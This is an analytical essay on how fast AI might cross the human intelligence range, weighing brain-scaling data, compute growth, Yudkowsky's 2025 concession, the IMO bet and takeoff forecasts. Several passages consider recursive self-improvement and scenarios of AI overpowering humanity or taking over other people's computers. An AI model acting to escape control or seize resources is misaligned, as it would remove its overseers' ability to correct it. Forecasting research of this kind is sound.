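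Neuron counts also leave out much of what makes up training compute. Greenblatt mentions evidence that chimpanzees have fewer synapses per cortical neuron than people do, which would widen the gap between the species. People also spend longer learning before adulthood. Multiplying a brain's operations per second by the time it spends learning gives a closer match to training compute. Very rough estimates of this kind are about 2 × 10²¹ operations for a cat, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a human. This puts the raven 2.7 OOMs below us and the cat 3.7, so a human range of two to four OOMs is still as wide as the distance from a bird or a cat to a person.

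The mismatch is clearest when the human relation between brain size and IQ is applied to chimpanzees. Among people, a brain 12% larger goes with an IQ about 0.3 SDs higher. A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person, a difference of about ten successive 12% steps. If neuron count is treated like brain volume, a chimpanzee's IQ should be 3 SDs below the human average, or 55. The widest versions of the human range put the village idiot at that level. The estimate can't be right, because people with an IQ of 55 talk and chimpanzees don't. Either size matters much more between species than within one, or something besides size separates chimpanzees from people. Language is an obvious candidate. Even a person with a modest brain inherits the words, tools and habits that earlier generations worked out, while a chimpanzee inherits almost none of them.

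Brain volume is another way to compare the two gaps, but the result depends on whether we subtract or divide. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The largest man's brain exceeds the smallest man's by 450 cubic centimetres, and the smallest man's exceeds the largest chimpanzee's by 550. From these differences, Alexander suggests very tentatively that the village idiot might be as far from Einstein as from a chimpanzee. In ratios, however, the largest man's brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest man's, which is at least 2.1 times the size of a chimpanzee's. Alexander also compares human intelligence to the size of whales, noting that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. This too is true only by subtraction, since by ratio the two whales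 are nearly the same size and the bacterium and the elephant are about as far apart as living things get. The estimates for AI are all ratios, so it is fair to compare them with other ratios, and the ratios of brain volume support Yudkowsky's spacing.

Neuroscientists might reject the idea of ranking animals on a single line of intelligence. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, holds that large primates aren't uniformly more intelligent than other mammals in any meaningful sense. If so, the mouse has no single position on the line, and its distance from a human depends on the task.

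### What compute can tell us about brains

Comparing people with one another adds to the doubt that the animal comparison casts on compute as a measure of the distance between minds. A gap of 50 IQ points corresponds to about one OOM of effective compute at the highest rate for language models and nearly three at Greenblatt's. But the brains of two people that far apart don't differ by close to a factor of ten, let alone several hundred. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gathers three studies that counted neurons in the cortex. The counts ran from 10 to 25 billion in one, 14.7 to 32 billion in another and 7.2 to 14.4 billion in the third, so the highest in each was 2 to 2.5 times the lowest. None of the studies was designed to include geniuses, so the true extremes may be somewhat further apart, but a tenfold difference would be hard to miss.

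Energy use also rules out a human brain with ten times as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans, so a brain's energy needs grow in proportion to its number of neurons. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The larger brain would need about 200, more than the whole body uses at rest.

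The LessWrong post on the logarithmic scale suggests that a 50-point IQ difference could come from something other than more computation. The smarter brain may use its neurons more efficiently, learn from better experience or start with better inborn expectations about the world. The post also suggests that most neurons deal with sight and movement, which IQ tests hardly touch. If only a small fraction of the brain does abstract reasoning, that fraction might vary a good deal between people while the total barely changes. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes. The post describes its estimate of the human range, nearly two orders of magnitude, as surprising because adult heights and weights vary far less.

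The width of the human range in compute depends on how current training methods respond to scale. If it takes a hundred times the compute to raise a model from the level of an average student to that of an excellent one, a better method can change that factor while the students stay the same. In Epoch AI's comparison, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so each further order of magnitude of compute is worth more with transformers and the human range is narrower. Researchers who measured the range with LSTMs would have placed Einstein further from the village idiot than researchers who used transformers, and the next such improvement would narrow the gap again.

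A human range of several orders of magnitude therefore doesn't refute the design claim. Two brains can be very similar in design even if a language model needs a thousand times more computation to imitate one than the other. A narrow range wouldn't confirm the claim either, since it could equally mean that developers had found an efficient way to improve models.

The design claim has a problem, because the evidence for it also makes the chimpanzee look close to us. When Yudkowsky's essay came out on the blog Overcoming Bias, a commenter said he had undersold his point, since mice have all the brain parts he listed, and so the distance from mouse to Einstein must be tiny too. The 2026 review supports the anatomical point, reporting that almost all the structures and cell types in a mouse brain also occur in primates. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, but *Brain scaling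 in mammalian evolution* reports that its mass, its volumes of grey and white matter and the share of its neurons in the cortex are what one would expect of a primate brain with that many neurons.

The first half of the claim, that human brains differ little in design, still looks sound. But the contrast with the chimpanzee that Yudkowsky drew in *My Childhood Role Model* is weaker, because if a human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain, much of its difference from a chimpanzee's is one of scale, and not a very large one. Human anatomy and development did diverge from those of other primates in several ways, and some of the changes may matter a great deal. But there is no unit for measuring differences in design, so whether these changes add up to a large distance is a matter of judgement.

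Yudkowsky defends the second half of the argument, that far more intelligence is possible, by arguing that the brain is badly suited to abstract work. It evolved for hunting and social disputes, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. Alexander mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken as far as it can go, could produce people a hundred SDs above average. A human range of six to ten SDs would then be a small part of what human brains alone could reach. Hsu's figure extrapolates from living people to far beyond anyone who has ever lived, so it is weak evidence that any particular level is reachable, but it does make it less likely that Einstein was near the limit.

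### How broad human cognition is

People who think the human range is narrow usually point to abilities with a true zero and equal units, which IQ lacks. David Wechsler, the psychologist behind the most widely used IQ tests, collected such measurements in 1935 and compared the best of a thousand people with the worst. In many abilities, from running to memory, the best was only two or three times as good. On a standard memory test, most people can repeat four or five digits backwards, with a standard deviation of less than one digit, while a computer can store trillions. This looks very much like Yudkowsky's line, with all humans bunched at the left.

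But trained memory performers can reach spans of hundreds of digits. If we count them, human digit spans vary by a factor of about a hundred. As in Go, the width of the human range depends on how we account for practice.

Expert work looks far more unequal. Besides the tenfold gap among Shockley's researchers, AI Impacts mentions a tenfold difference in productivity said to exist among programmers, which others dispute, and pupils who must work ten times as hard as their classmates to pass. These gaps are compatible with Wechsler's if achievement is the product of several abilities. Suppose that writing a good scientific paper depends on five abilities, and that in each the best of a thousand people is 2.5 times as good as the worst. If people rank the same in all five, the best scientist outdoes the worst by a factor of 2.5⁵, or about 98. If the five abilities vary independently, the factor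 is only about 8, because hardly anyone is at the top in all of them.

Work that needs many steps to go right has a similar effect. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step proof without error 60% of the time, while someone who gets each step right 75% of the time does so only 6% of the time. A seemingly small difference in ability thus produces a tenfold difference in output. AI that improved steadily on single steps would go from hopeless to impressive at the whole task rather suddenly, as the village-idiot-to-Einstein argument predicts. How suddenly depends on how much compute it takes to become more reliable. Going from 75% to 95% means making a fifth as many mistakes, which may take a lot.

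In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Matthew Barnett (2019) thinks the dispute comes partly from confusing the ability to learn with competence, which is what someone has already learned. He takes the distinction from Eric Drexler, who writes on advanced AI and nanotechnology. Magnus Carlsen could beat Barnett at chess while blindfolded, but Carlsen has played for hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all. Barnett believes that people with equal background knowledge and motivation would learn most new tasks at roughly the same rate. In a stronger version of his view, most people could learn nearly anything the best can learn if they really tried, whereas a mouse could never learn chess.

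On this view, both sides are right about different things. The range of human competence is wide because people practise different things for different lengths of time, but the range of human learning ability is narrow. The crossing times for chess, Go and programming all concern competence. AlphaGo needed about a hundred million games to reach the level of Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 50,000. When it passed him in competence, it was still learning about 2,000 times (3.3 orders of magnitude) more slowly per game. So an AI can exceed the human range of competence before its learning ability reaches the human range.

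Barnett offers little data for equal learning rates, and one experiment from the 1960s is evidence against them. Psychologists taught monkeys, chimpanzees and people to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. Chimpanzees therefore needed 1.7 times as many trials as the children, who needed 5.5 times as many as the best human learners. This is a rare test of apes and people learning the same task, and the human range was wider than the gap between chimpanzees and children. But the comparison uses young children rather than village idiots, and it comes from a single study of a very simple task. Barnett later put his thesis more modestly, saying that people differ much less in how fast they learn new tasks than in how well they perform learned ones.

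His other explanation covers people who can't learn calculus however hard they try. He compares people to a hundred identical widget-making machines, each with a different random part broken. Some stop, some slow down or fail now and then, and some carry on because the part didn't matter, but their designs are still almost identical. Grace makes the same point about harmful mutations. Barnett adds that people with no broken parts would have very similar learning ability, but no such people exist, so some variation remains even near the top.

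The explanation fits the evidence poorly if the damage is general. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) observes that faults affecting the whole brain, such as poorer connections or less efficient neurons, should make a person worse at nearly everything. Abilities do tend to go together, but many people are brilliant in several fields and bad at mathematics. Barnett's machines are consistent with this if the brain has specialised parts and each person has a different set of faults. In that case, people have no single ranking from the village idiot to Einstein, and an AI could pass the same person early in one subject and late in another.

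Damaged brains also leave the human range without a fixed lower end. AI Impacts points out that human performance on most tasks extends down to zero, since some people are in a coma, and that there seem to be people at every level from there to world champion. The fraction of the road that is human therefore depends on how much damage a brain may have and still count.

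## Does a crossing of years refute the expectation of hours or days?

Some of the shortest forecasts were about how long AI would take to cross the human range, and a crossing of years refutes those. Others were about an AI that has begun to rewrite its own code without human help. A crossing of years doesn't refute these, because no developer has yet shown an AI that can do this from start to finish. Yudkowsky's forecast can be read either way, although in 2025 he accepted that he had been wrong about the time.

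### What people expected

Yudkowsky made his best-known statement about speed in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began on their shared blog in 2008. He expected AI capability to rise fast at some point, inside one project rather than across the whole economy. He defined "fast" as "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected the resulting AI to be far more intelligent than anything else in existence and able to quickly develop technology that would take people decades, probably including machines that build things molecule by molecule.

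*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Yudkowsky's scenario. A small team with some new insights works in a basement until its AI is "smart enough to reprogram itself", and the intelligence explosion follows. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had the right nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

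Scott Alexander gave a longer time in an essay about OpenAI's original plan to share its work openly. In his example of a hard takeoff, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February, it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. He was explaining what Bostrom and others feared and gave no probability for such a takeoff.

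| Statement | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, debating Hanson | AI that can reprogram itself | Far beyond any human | Hours to weeks |
| Bostrom's talk, 2015 | Village idiot | Beyond Ed Witten | "A few moments" |
| Alexander on hard takeoff | A cow | Riemann hypothesis and a ring around the sun | One month |
| Alexander, 2017, as a possibility | Average person | Einstein | One day |

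The last three all include a large part of the human range, so a crossing of several years contradicts them. It may or may not contradict Yudkowsky's, because he didn't say how able an AI must be before it can usefully reprogram itself. If it has to match a good AI researcher, AI could take years to cross most of the human range before his weeks or hours begin. If a much less able AI can do it, the weeks or hours include the crossing, and a crossing of years contradicts him.

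People who worked with Yudkowsky took him to mean the second. A former employee of his institute recalled in 2025 that he seemed to expect AI to go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The former employee added that many of the predictions people around the institute made at the time make sense only on this stronger view. This recollection fits the basement scenario, in which AI has little effect on the world until one team's program takes off, though it is one person's memory and not a published forecast.

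### How much faster progress would have to be

If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows by about 0.7% a day. At that pace, AI could cross the human range in one day only if a model at the top of the range needed 0.7% more effective compute than a model at the bottom. The narrowest estimate of the range so far, from a median employee of an AI company to its best researchers, is 0.9 OOMs, or a factor of eight. The widest is 7.9 OOMs, or a factor of nearly 80 million.

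A day's progress is also tiny in IQ points. At rates of 18 to 50 points per OOM, models gain 0.06 to 0.16 points a day, or about 2 to 5 points a month. At that pace, an AI at the level of the cow in Alexander's example on 1 January would still be at about that level on 1 February.

For AI to cross even two OOMs in a day, effective compute would have to double every 3.6 hours. At fifteenfold growth a year, it doubles about every 93 days. The table shows how many times faster it would have to double for three widths of the human range.

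| Width | Time at the current rate | To cross in a month | To cross in a week | To cross in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 1.7 years | 21 times | 89 times | 620 times |
| 4 OOMs | 3.4 years | 41 times | 177 times | 1,240 times |
| 7.9 OOMs | 6.7 years | 82 times | 350 times | 2,450 times |

Errors in the width or the growth rate can't explain factors this large. Even if algorithms improved fiftyfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, AI would need ten months to cross two OOMs. Aschenbrenner's automated researchers, who gain five OOMs in a year, would need nearly five months. His scenario is among the fastest that people now defend in detail, and it is still about twenty times too slow for a crossing in a week.

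A speed-up of several hundredfold would have to come almost entirely from software, because companies can't build chips and power stations in a week. Frontier training runs also last for months, so the AI would have to find improvements that work without a long retraining, or take over many computers that other people own. Yudkowsky did expect the gains to come from code. The calculation can't rule that out, because it only projects the rate of progress set by human researchers, but an expectation of hours then depends almost entirely on self-improvement.

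The division also treats growth as smooth, while companies release models in steps. If the human range were two OOMs wide, a step of 2.5 OOMs, like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, could take the best available AI across the whole range in a single day, when the new model was released. This hasn't happened with language models. Developers have released many models that fall between a weak human and the best human, and the best AI has stayed in that range for years.

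A crossing within a single training run can be much faster, as when AlphaGo Zero overtook the thousand best human Go players in about a day. People who expected a crossing in a day were right about that run, because DeepMind already had a method that worked well beyond the level of the best human. Yudkowsky's scenario would have resembled that run if a team had found such a method for general intelligence before anyone built a mediocre general AI, but the mediocre ones came first.

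### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025 an X user wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was "completely wrong", and that this was the biggest lesson of recent years. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the gap, "at least partially out of youthful idealism".

He also said in his defence that his peers had seldom offered a clear bet against him, and that he had won one of the few they did offer. He added that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. Seven per cent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, so even by his defence, the crossing could have taken far longer than the weeks or hours discussed in the debate.

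The remark about GPT-4o and o1 implies a shorter crossing that was still unfinished when Yudkowsky wrote. If AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024, it had been in the human range for about a year by then, and he didn't claim that it had reached Einstein's.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, welcomed the reply but thought it overdue. He had long regarded the claim about the village idiot and Einstein as "the most obvious example" of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about how AI would develop. As far as he knew, they had never publicly addressed the mistake, though it had become clearer over the previous eight years. He wanted to know why Yudkowsky had got it wrong, how the correction affected his other views, and how long he now expected AI to take to move between levels of intelligence.

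Adam Scholl, another participant in the discussion, was puzzled by the criticism. He understood the 2008 essay to argue that the known differences in intelligence between people, or between people and animals, tell us little about how much more intelligence is possible in principle. On that reading, no result from a language model bears on the argument, so he asked what evidence Shlegeris had in mind.

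Shlegeris conceded immediately. He said he had been sloppy and had read the essay as a claim about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next. He agreed with the essay's actual point, though he wished Yudkowsky had stated it more clearly. He also wondered whether Yudkowsky had misread his own essay in the same way, since Yudkowsky's posts on X seemed to be about time.

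Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. He confirmed that he had meant the time AI takes to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and he hadn't thought that either of them was discussing how much room there is above human intelligence.

So Scholl was right about the essay, and Shlegeris was right about what Yudkowsky had believed. The concession rules out the easiest defence, that readers had invented a forecast, but it doesn't specify how long he once expected AI to take to cross the human range. Because he wrote "apparently", he could still argue that current models only look as able as a person, though that is a separate dispute about whether they are the right test.

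Others in the discussion thought he had conceded too much. One wrote that even if AI needed another ten years and two theoretical breakthroughs to get past Einstein, the curve would still be close to vertical. The former employee of Yudkowsky's institute answered that ten years is short on a cosmic scale, but that Yudkowsky had seemed to claim much more. The former employee has the better argument, because a forecast that fits ten years as well as ten hours gives no reason to expect ten hours.

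### The bet

Yudkowsky didn't say which bet he had won. It was most likely one with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI who expects AI to develop more gradually. A commenter in the 2025 discussion also credited Yudkowsky with winning that bet. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school pupils, in which contestants write proofs for six problems over two days.

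Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives the terms. Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They staked "epistemic credit" rather than money. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if it didn't.

Yudkowsky gave a gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so an observer who had trusted them equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold. That factor of two is one bit of evidence. If there were no gold, the observer would compare 92% with 84% and trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Christiano later played this down, saying it would be reasonable to change one's mind very little because neither of them had thought hard about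 the question.

Yudkowsky and Christiano worded the bet's deadline slightly differently. The prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes Yudkowsky as saying "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano required an AI built before the contest itself. He explained in a comment that the looser "end of 2025" wording came from early in their conversation, before he had looked at actual problems and medal thresholds.

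The difference hardly mattered, because the models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold at the July 2025 contest. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs for the company, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. The contest's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's, so that result is the better evidence. Yudkowsky seems entitled to say that he won.

He also deserves credit for the odds. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, more than three years after the bet, the market was only at about 40%. Alexander Wei, who announced the result, recalled that in 2021 he had forecast a score of 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a much easier test, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic. But experts can badly underestimate AI progress even when it takes much longer than a week.

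But the bet specified a medal and a date, not the time between two levels of ability. DeepMind had announced a silver-level result in July 2024, so the step from silver to gold took a year. That is fast compared with chess, but far from overnight. Yudkowsky had also given gold a probability of just over 16%, so he wasn't predicting that it would happen. One commenter on the bet believed that most people in deep learning would have given a higher probability, and many of them expected AI to improve gradually. Christiano was uneasy that Yudkowsky's side of the bet was the less unusual one.

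Luck also played some part. Christiano had pointed out that a gold medal can require solving only four or five problems and that the problems in some years suit machines. By one difficulty rating, 2025 was the first time in twenty years that five of the six problems were fairly easy. OpenAI's model produced no solution to the sixth. Christiano had said in advance that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in some years without solving the hardest problems.

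### What the sceptics got right

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that progress depends heavily on computing power and on what he called content, the accumulated knowledge a system can draw on. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* judges that this view fits the following decade better than the basement scenario does. Huge amounts of computation and data have been central to recent progress, and the companies that have them employ thousands of people. The post admits that it deliberately selects Yudkowsky's poor forecasts, and that Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either.

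The post also argues that Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden jump are weak. He pointed out that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and he thought the brain didn't look very complicated next to a computer operating system. He noted that natural selection, a simple process, had produced the human mind. And he argued that chimpanzees, which have mostly the same brain architecture as people, don't outperform us in any branch of science.

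These facts are compatible with a slow crossing. A short program can need a very long computation before it produces anything, as evolution did. The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is better evidence for a jump, but people also build on what others have learned. A participant in the 2025 discussion mentioned experiments in which children differed from chimpanzees more in how readily they copied others than in general problem-solving. If copying is the source of the human advantage, that supports Hanson's emphasis on content.

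Yudkowsky's defenders reply that Hanson made an equally important mistake in expecting many specialised systems, each with its own hard-won knowledge. Developers now use much the same design for law, mathematics, programming and conversation, so the record supports Yudkowsky on this point. But the general systems he expected needed the resources that Hanson had stressed, and acquiring those resources takes years.

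Christiano argues against a sudden jump on the grounds that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will use it. Google, for instance, has used machine learning to help design the chips that train its later models. Feedback then begins while people still do most of the work, and it strengthens gradually. This explains why AI could speed up research without crossing the human range within hours.

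The opposing view is that progress looks gradual only on the right graph. One reader of Alexander's summary of the debate argued that AlphaGo's strength would have risen smoothly on a chart drawn inside DeepMind between 2014 and 2018, but everyone outside saw a sudden leap. Another reader thought that the pieces of AlphaGo had existed for years in published papers, and that one well-funded team had put them together. General AI might arrive the same way, after a period in which each separate part looked harmless.

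This is a fair warning about predictions of smoothness, since people can usually find, after the fact, some measure that rose steadily. It is a weaker defense of the expectation of hours or days. The progress inside DeepMind still took four years, however sudden the result looked from outside. And for language models, the measures were public while the progress was happening. Greenblatt said in the 2025 discussion that the length of task AI can complete had kept rising smoothly, if anything somewhat faster than before, and that he saw nothing that had clearly stalled.

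One participant in that discussion reread part of a 2021 dialogue on takeoff between Yudkowsky and Christiano, and judged that Christiano had done slightly better. Christiano had expected AI to attract more revenue and investment before it became fully general, and to improve more smoothly at programming. Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions, so his view is hard to score. When Christiano looked for something to bet on, the two of them found no claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that would be settled before the end of the world.

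### Fast by a different clock

Christiano measures takeoff by world output instead of ability. He calls a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. At its recent growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy doubles in about 23 years.

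A crossing of several years can easily be part of a fast takeoff in this sense. Suppose AI moves from the village idiot to Einstein over four years, while companies are still learning how to use it, and world output grows by 3%, 4%, 6% and 10% in those years. Output has then risen by 25%. If it doubles in the fifth year, it will have done so without first doubling over a four-year period, and Christiano would have to call the takeoff fast.

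Conversely, an AI might pass from village idiot to Einstein in a laboratory in one week, and people might then need years to build the robots, factories and power stations that turn its ideas into goods. Output could double over four years before it first doubled in one. Christiano would call this takeoff slow, even though Bostrom's few moments would have been nearly right for the crossing.

Christiano gave the definition because he cares about the state of the world when incredibly powerful AI arrives. He expects very powerful AI to come first and raise economic growth to perhaps 50% a year. He expects growth to take years rather than months to go from there to 100%, so incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal. In 2022 he offered Yudkowsky a bet on a milder version of this prediction, giving more than a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth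 above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could have collected only when the end of the world looked near.

In the 2025 discussion, Scholl used the definition to argue that the takeoff debate was still open. World output had not doubled in four years or in one, and he saw no clear effect of AI on it, so takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun. Someone else answered that it had begun under conditions nobody had modelled, with AI that was better than most people at some things and was already speeding up programming and mathematics. The reply was that if powerful AI is close, a fast takeoff is more likely, because the world has not yet been through the large changes Christiano expects to come first.

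If world output first doubles in a single year beginning in 2030, the takeoff is slow only if output also doubles between 2026 and 2030. That would take average growth of 19% a year, six times the recent rate. Anyone who expects an economic explosion by the end of the decade is therefore close to predicting a fast takeoff, even if AI has by then spent six years between the village idiot and Einstein.

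## Do today's models test the argument at all?

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fears about AI think he conceded too much in 2025, when he accepted that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. The systems now crossing the human range are language models, which learn in an unusual way, and a different kind of AI might cross it much faster. Other defenders of the argument accept today's pace but expect progress to speed up once AI takes over AI research. It is also unclear whether today's models are really crossing the human range, because a model that wins mathematics medals may still be worse than a weak employee at a job that lasts for months.

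### Learning by imitation

Thane Ruthenis, who took part in the online discussion of Yudkowsky's concession, blames the slow crossing on how developers train language models. During pretraining, a model starts from random settings and learns to predict human-written text. It reaches roughly ordinary human ability within months because the internet contains an enormous amount of ordinary human writing. There is no equally large record of how the ablest people think, so developers have to improve the data and methods step by step. Ruthenis regards reinforcement learning (RL) as a poor substitute that uses compute less efficiently and produces less general skills.

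If he is right, the crossing is slow because there are too few examples, and the gap between the village idiot and Einstein may be as small as Yudkowsky drew it. An AI that didn't need human examples could pass both without slowing down.

Greenblatt answered that the measurements show no such slowdown. The length of task that models can complete grew at least as fast after GPT-4 as it did while developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining. Similarly, in his comparisons of exams and contests, models gained about one standard deviation per order of magnitude from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about the same from o1-preview to o3, where most of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

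Ruthenis replied that Greenblatt was comparing finished models with one another, when he should have looked inside a single training run. Ruthenis argued that within a run, ability rises quickly to about human level without any new ideas from people, while every advance beyond that level requires new human research. Yudkowsky had imagined one run that would take a system from random settings through the human range and far beyond it. Another participant thought Ruthenis and Greenblatt agreed about how ability grows and differed only in the time span over which they judged its suddenness.

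Ruthenis is right that smooth progress between models can't rule out his contrast. But the contrast doesn't show that a shortage of expert text is the cause. GPT-2 also learned from human writing in a single run, and it ended far below the village idiot. GPT-3 learned the same way with about 300 times the compute and ended much higher. The level each run reached depended heavily on its size, so a run that ends near ordinary human ability may have been just large enough to get there.

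If the imitation reply is right, gains per OOM should shrink as models reach the level of the people who wrote their training text, especially in skills where expert writing is scarce and nobody can check answers automatically. Steady gains through that level in historical judgement or literary editing would count against it. Mathematics and programming are poor tests because computers can mark the answers, which lets RL make up for missing examples. Forecasting has a similar problem, since forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known.

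### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Another participant in the discussion suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. Language models are trained on far more text than any person could read, and they learn many procedures for solving problems from it. All this knowledge may hide how limited their reasoning is. If adding knowledge improves performance less than adding intelligence does, models will take longer to cross the human range when developers mostly add knowledge.

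Suppose, for illustration, that Einstein scores 12 points more than the village idiot on some test, and that a model gains three points when its intelligence doubles but only one when its knowledge doubles. Covering the gap would take four doublings of intelligence (1.2 OOMs) or twelve doublings of knowledge (3.6 OOMs). A researcher who measured the width of the human range with models that improved only in knowledge would therefore get three times its width in intelligence.

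The evidence for this reply is that AI needs many more examples than people do. AlphaGo played about 2,000 times as many games as Lee Sedol to reach his level, and a person improves far more from a thousand games of chess or Go than a program does. If the number of examples needed is the best measure of intelligence, today's models may still be below the village idiot.

A critic of this view answered that developers have hardly tried to make game-playing programs learn from fewer games, because a program can easily get more by playing against itself. By the critic's very rough figures, the programs' networks are also about 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than a human brain. Larger networks learn more from each example, so a network 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a brain should need more examples even if its learning method is as good as the brain's.

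The same critic doubted that intelligence can be separated from knowledge. Training people in one field seldom helps them much in a distant one, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own subject. If intelligence were a general ability separate from knowledge, skill ought to carry over more easily. The participant who proposed the distinction admitted that the distinction might be mistaken and that intelligence might just be knowledge of how to solve problems.

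A useful test would compare tasks that need a lot of knowledge with tasks that need little. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 need little, yet AI went from 3% to 95% on them in sixteen months. That is some evidence against the knowledge reply, although practice on similar puzzles may have helped. Stronger evidence would be a model that learned unfamiliar skills from as few examples as a person and still took years to get from weak to outstanding human performance.

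### A method nobody has built

In his 2025 *Foom and Doom* essays, Steven Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that works more like a brain and could cross the human range far faster than language models have, with much less compute. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at least shows that general intelligence doesn't require a data centre.

One participant in the 2025 discussion drew a similar forecast from Yudkowsky's diagram. They said that, with the right improvements, the chips, energy, time and lines of code that go into today's best models would already be enough to train and run a superintelligence. They pointed out that developers can now train a model as good as GPT-4 with far fewer resources than the original took.

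Existing hardware could make such a crossing abrupt. Even at the rates suggested by the comparison of brain sizes, a brain-like AI would need about one to three years to cross the human range if effective compute kept growing as it does now. But a developer who got the method working on a small computer and already owned one a thousand times larger could cover three OOMs, enough for the whole range at those rates, as soon as training finished on the larger machine. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects AI to transform the world soon, suspects that the later the decisive methods arrive, the faster the takeoff will be. His reasons are that vast amounts of compute will have piled up by then and that the first methods to work will probably use it wastefully.

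However, new methods have often taken years to mature. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) put a 30% chance on AI needing a scientific advance to get from excellent coding to excellent research, for example because research requires learning from less data. They guess that people working without AI would need about five years to make that advance, with an 80% interval of 2 to 15 years. Their precedent is game-playing AI, which took from 2015 to 2021 to get from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a program that learns from much less experience. They count this as about a decade, though it was closer to six years.

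Nobody has built the AI that Byrnes describes, so nobody can measure how fast it improves. Ruthenis expects progress to roughly follow Yudkowsky's chart once such a system appears, and the current record can't confirm or refute that. If language models are the wrong kind of AI for the test, their crossing time of one to three years isn't evidence for or against the argument. The reply would fail if someone built an AI that learned as efficiently as a person, gave it plenty of compute, and it still stayed between weak and strong human performance for years.

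### When AI takes over the research

Every crossing time so far is based on growth rates that companies reached while people directed the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the hypothesis that these rates will soon be out of date. AI already helps researchers write code, analyse papers and generate training data. A system that could carry out the whole research cycle, from choosing a question to testing the new model, might set off recursive self-improvement.

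In one of Greenblatt's examples, this feedback begins near the top of the human range, so nearly all of the acceleration comes after AI has almost finished the crossing. The AI starts 0.5 SDs below the best people in AI research and 1 SD below the best in other fields. Six OOMs of further progress add 7.2 SDs, which takes it about 6 SDs above the human range.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast starts a little lower, with a superhuman coder, an AI that programs as well as a company's best engineer but far faster and more cheaply. They wrote the forecast for AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research within a few years. For each step after that coder, they guessed how long people would need without AI or additional compute, and how many times faster AI would make the work.

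| From | To | People alone | AI speed-up at start | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best AI researcher | 4 years | 5 times | 0.3 years |
| Matches the best AI researcher | Far better than any AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Far better than any AI researcher | Far better than people at every cognitive task | 95 years | 250 times | 0.16 years |

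They also put a 15% chance on the first step taking no time, because the superhuman coder might already be an excellent researcher. Their median for the three steps together is about a year, with very wide error margins.

The forecast depends heavily on the gap between average and outstanding researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, while the forecasters themselves had guessed four. For research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, the answer was 3.25 times. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but few other figures exist.

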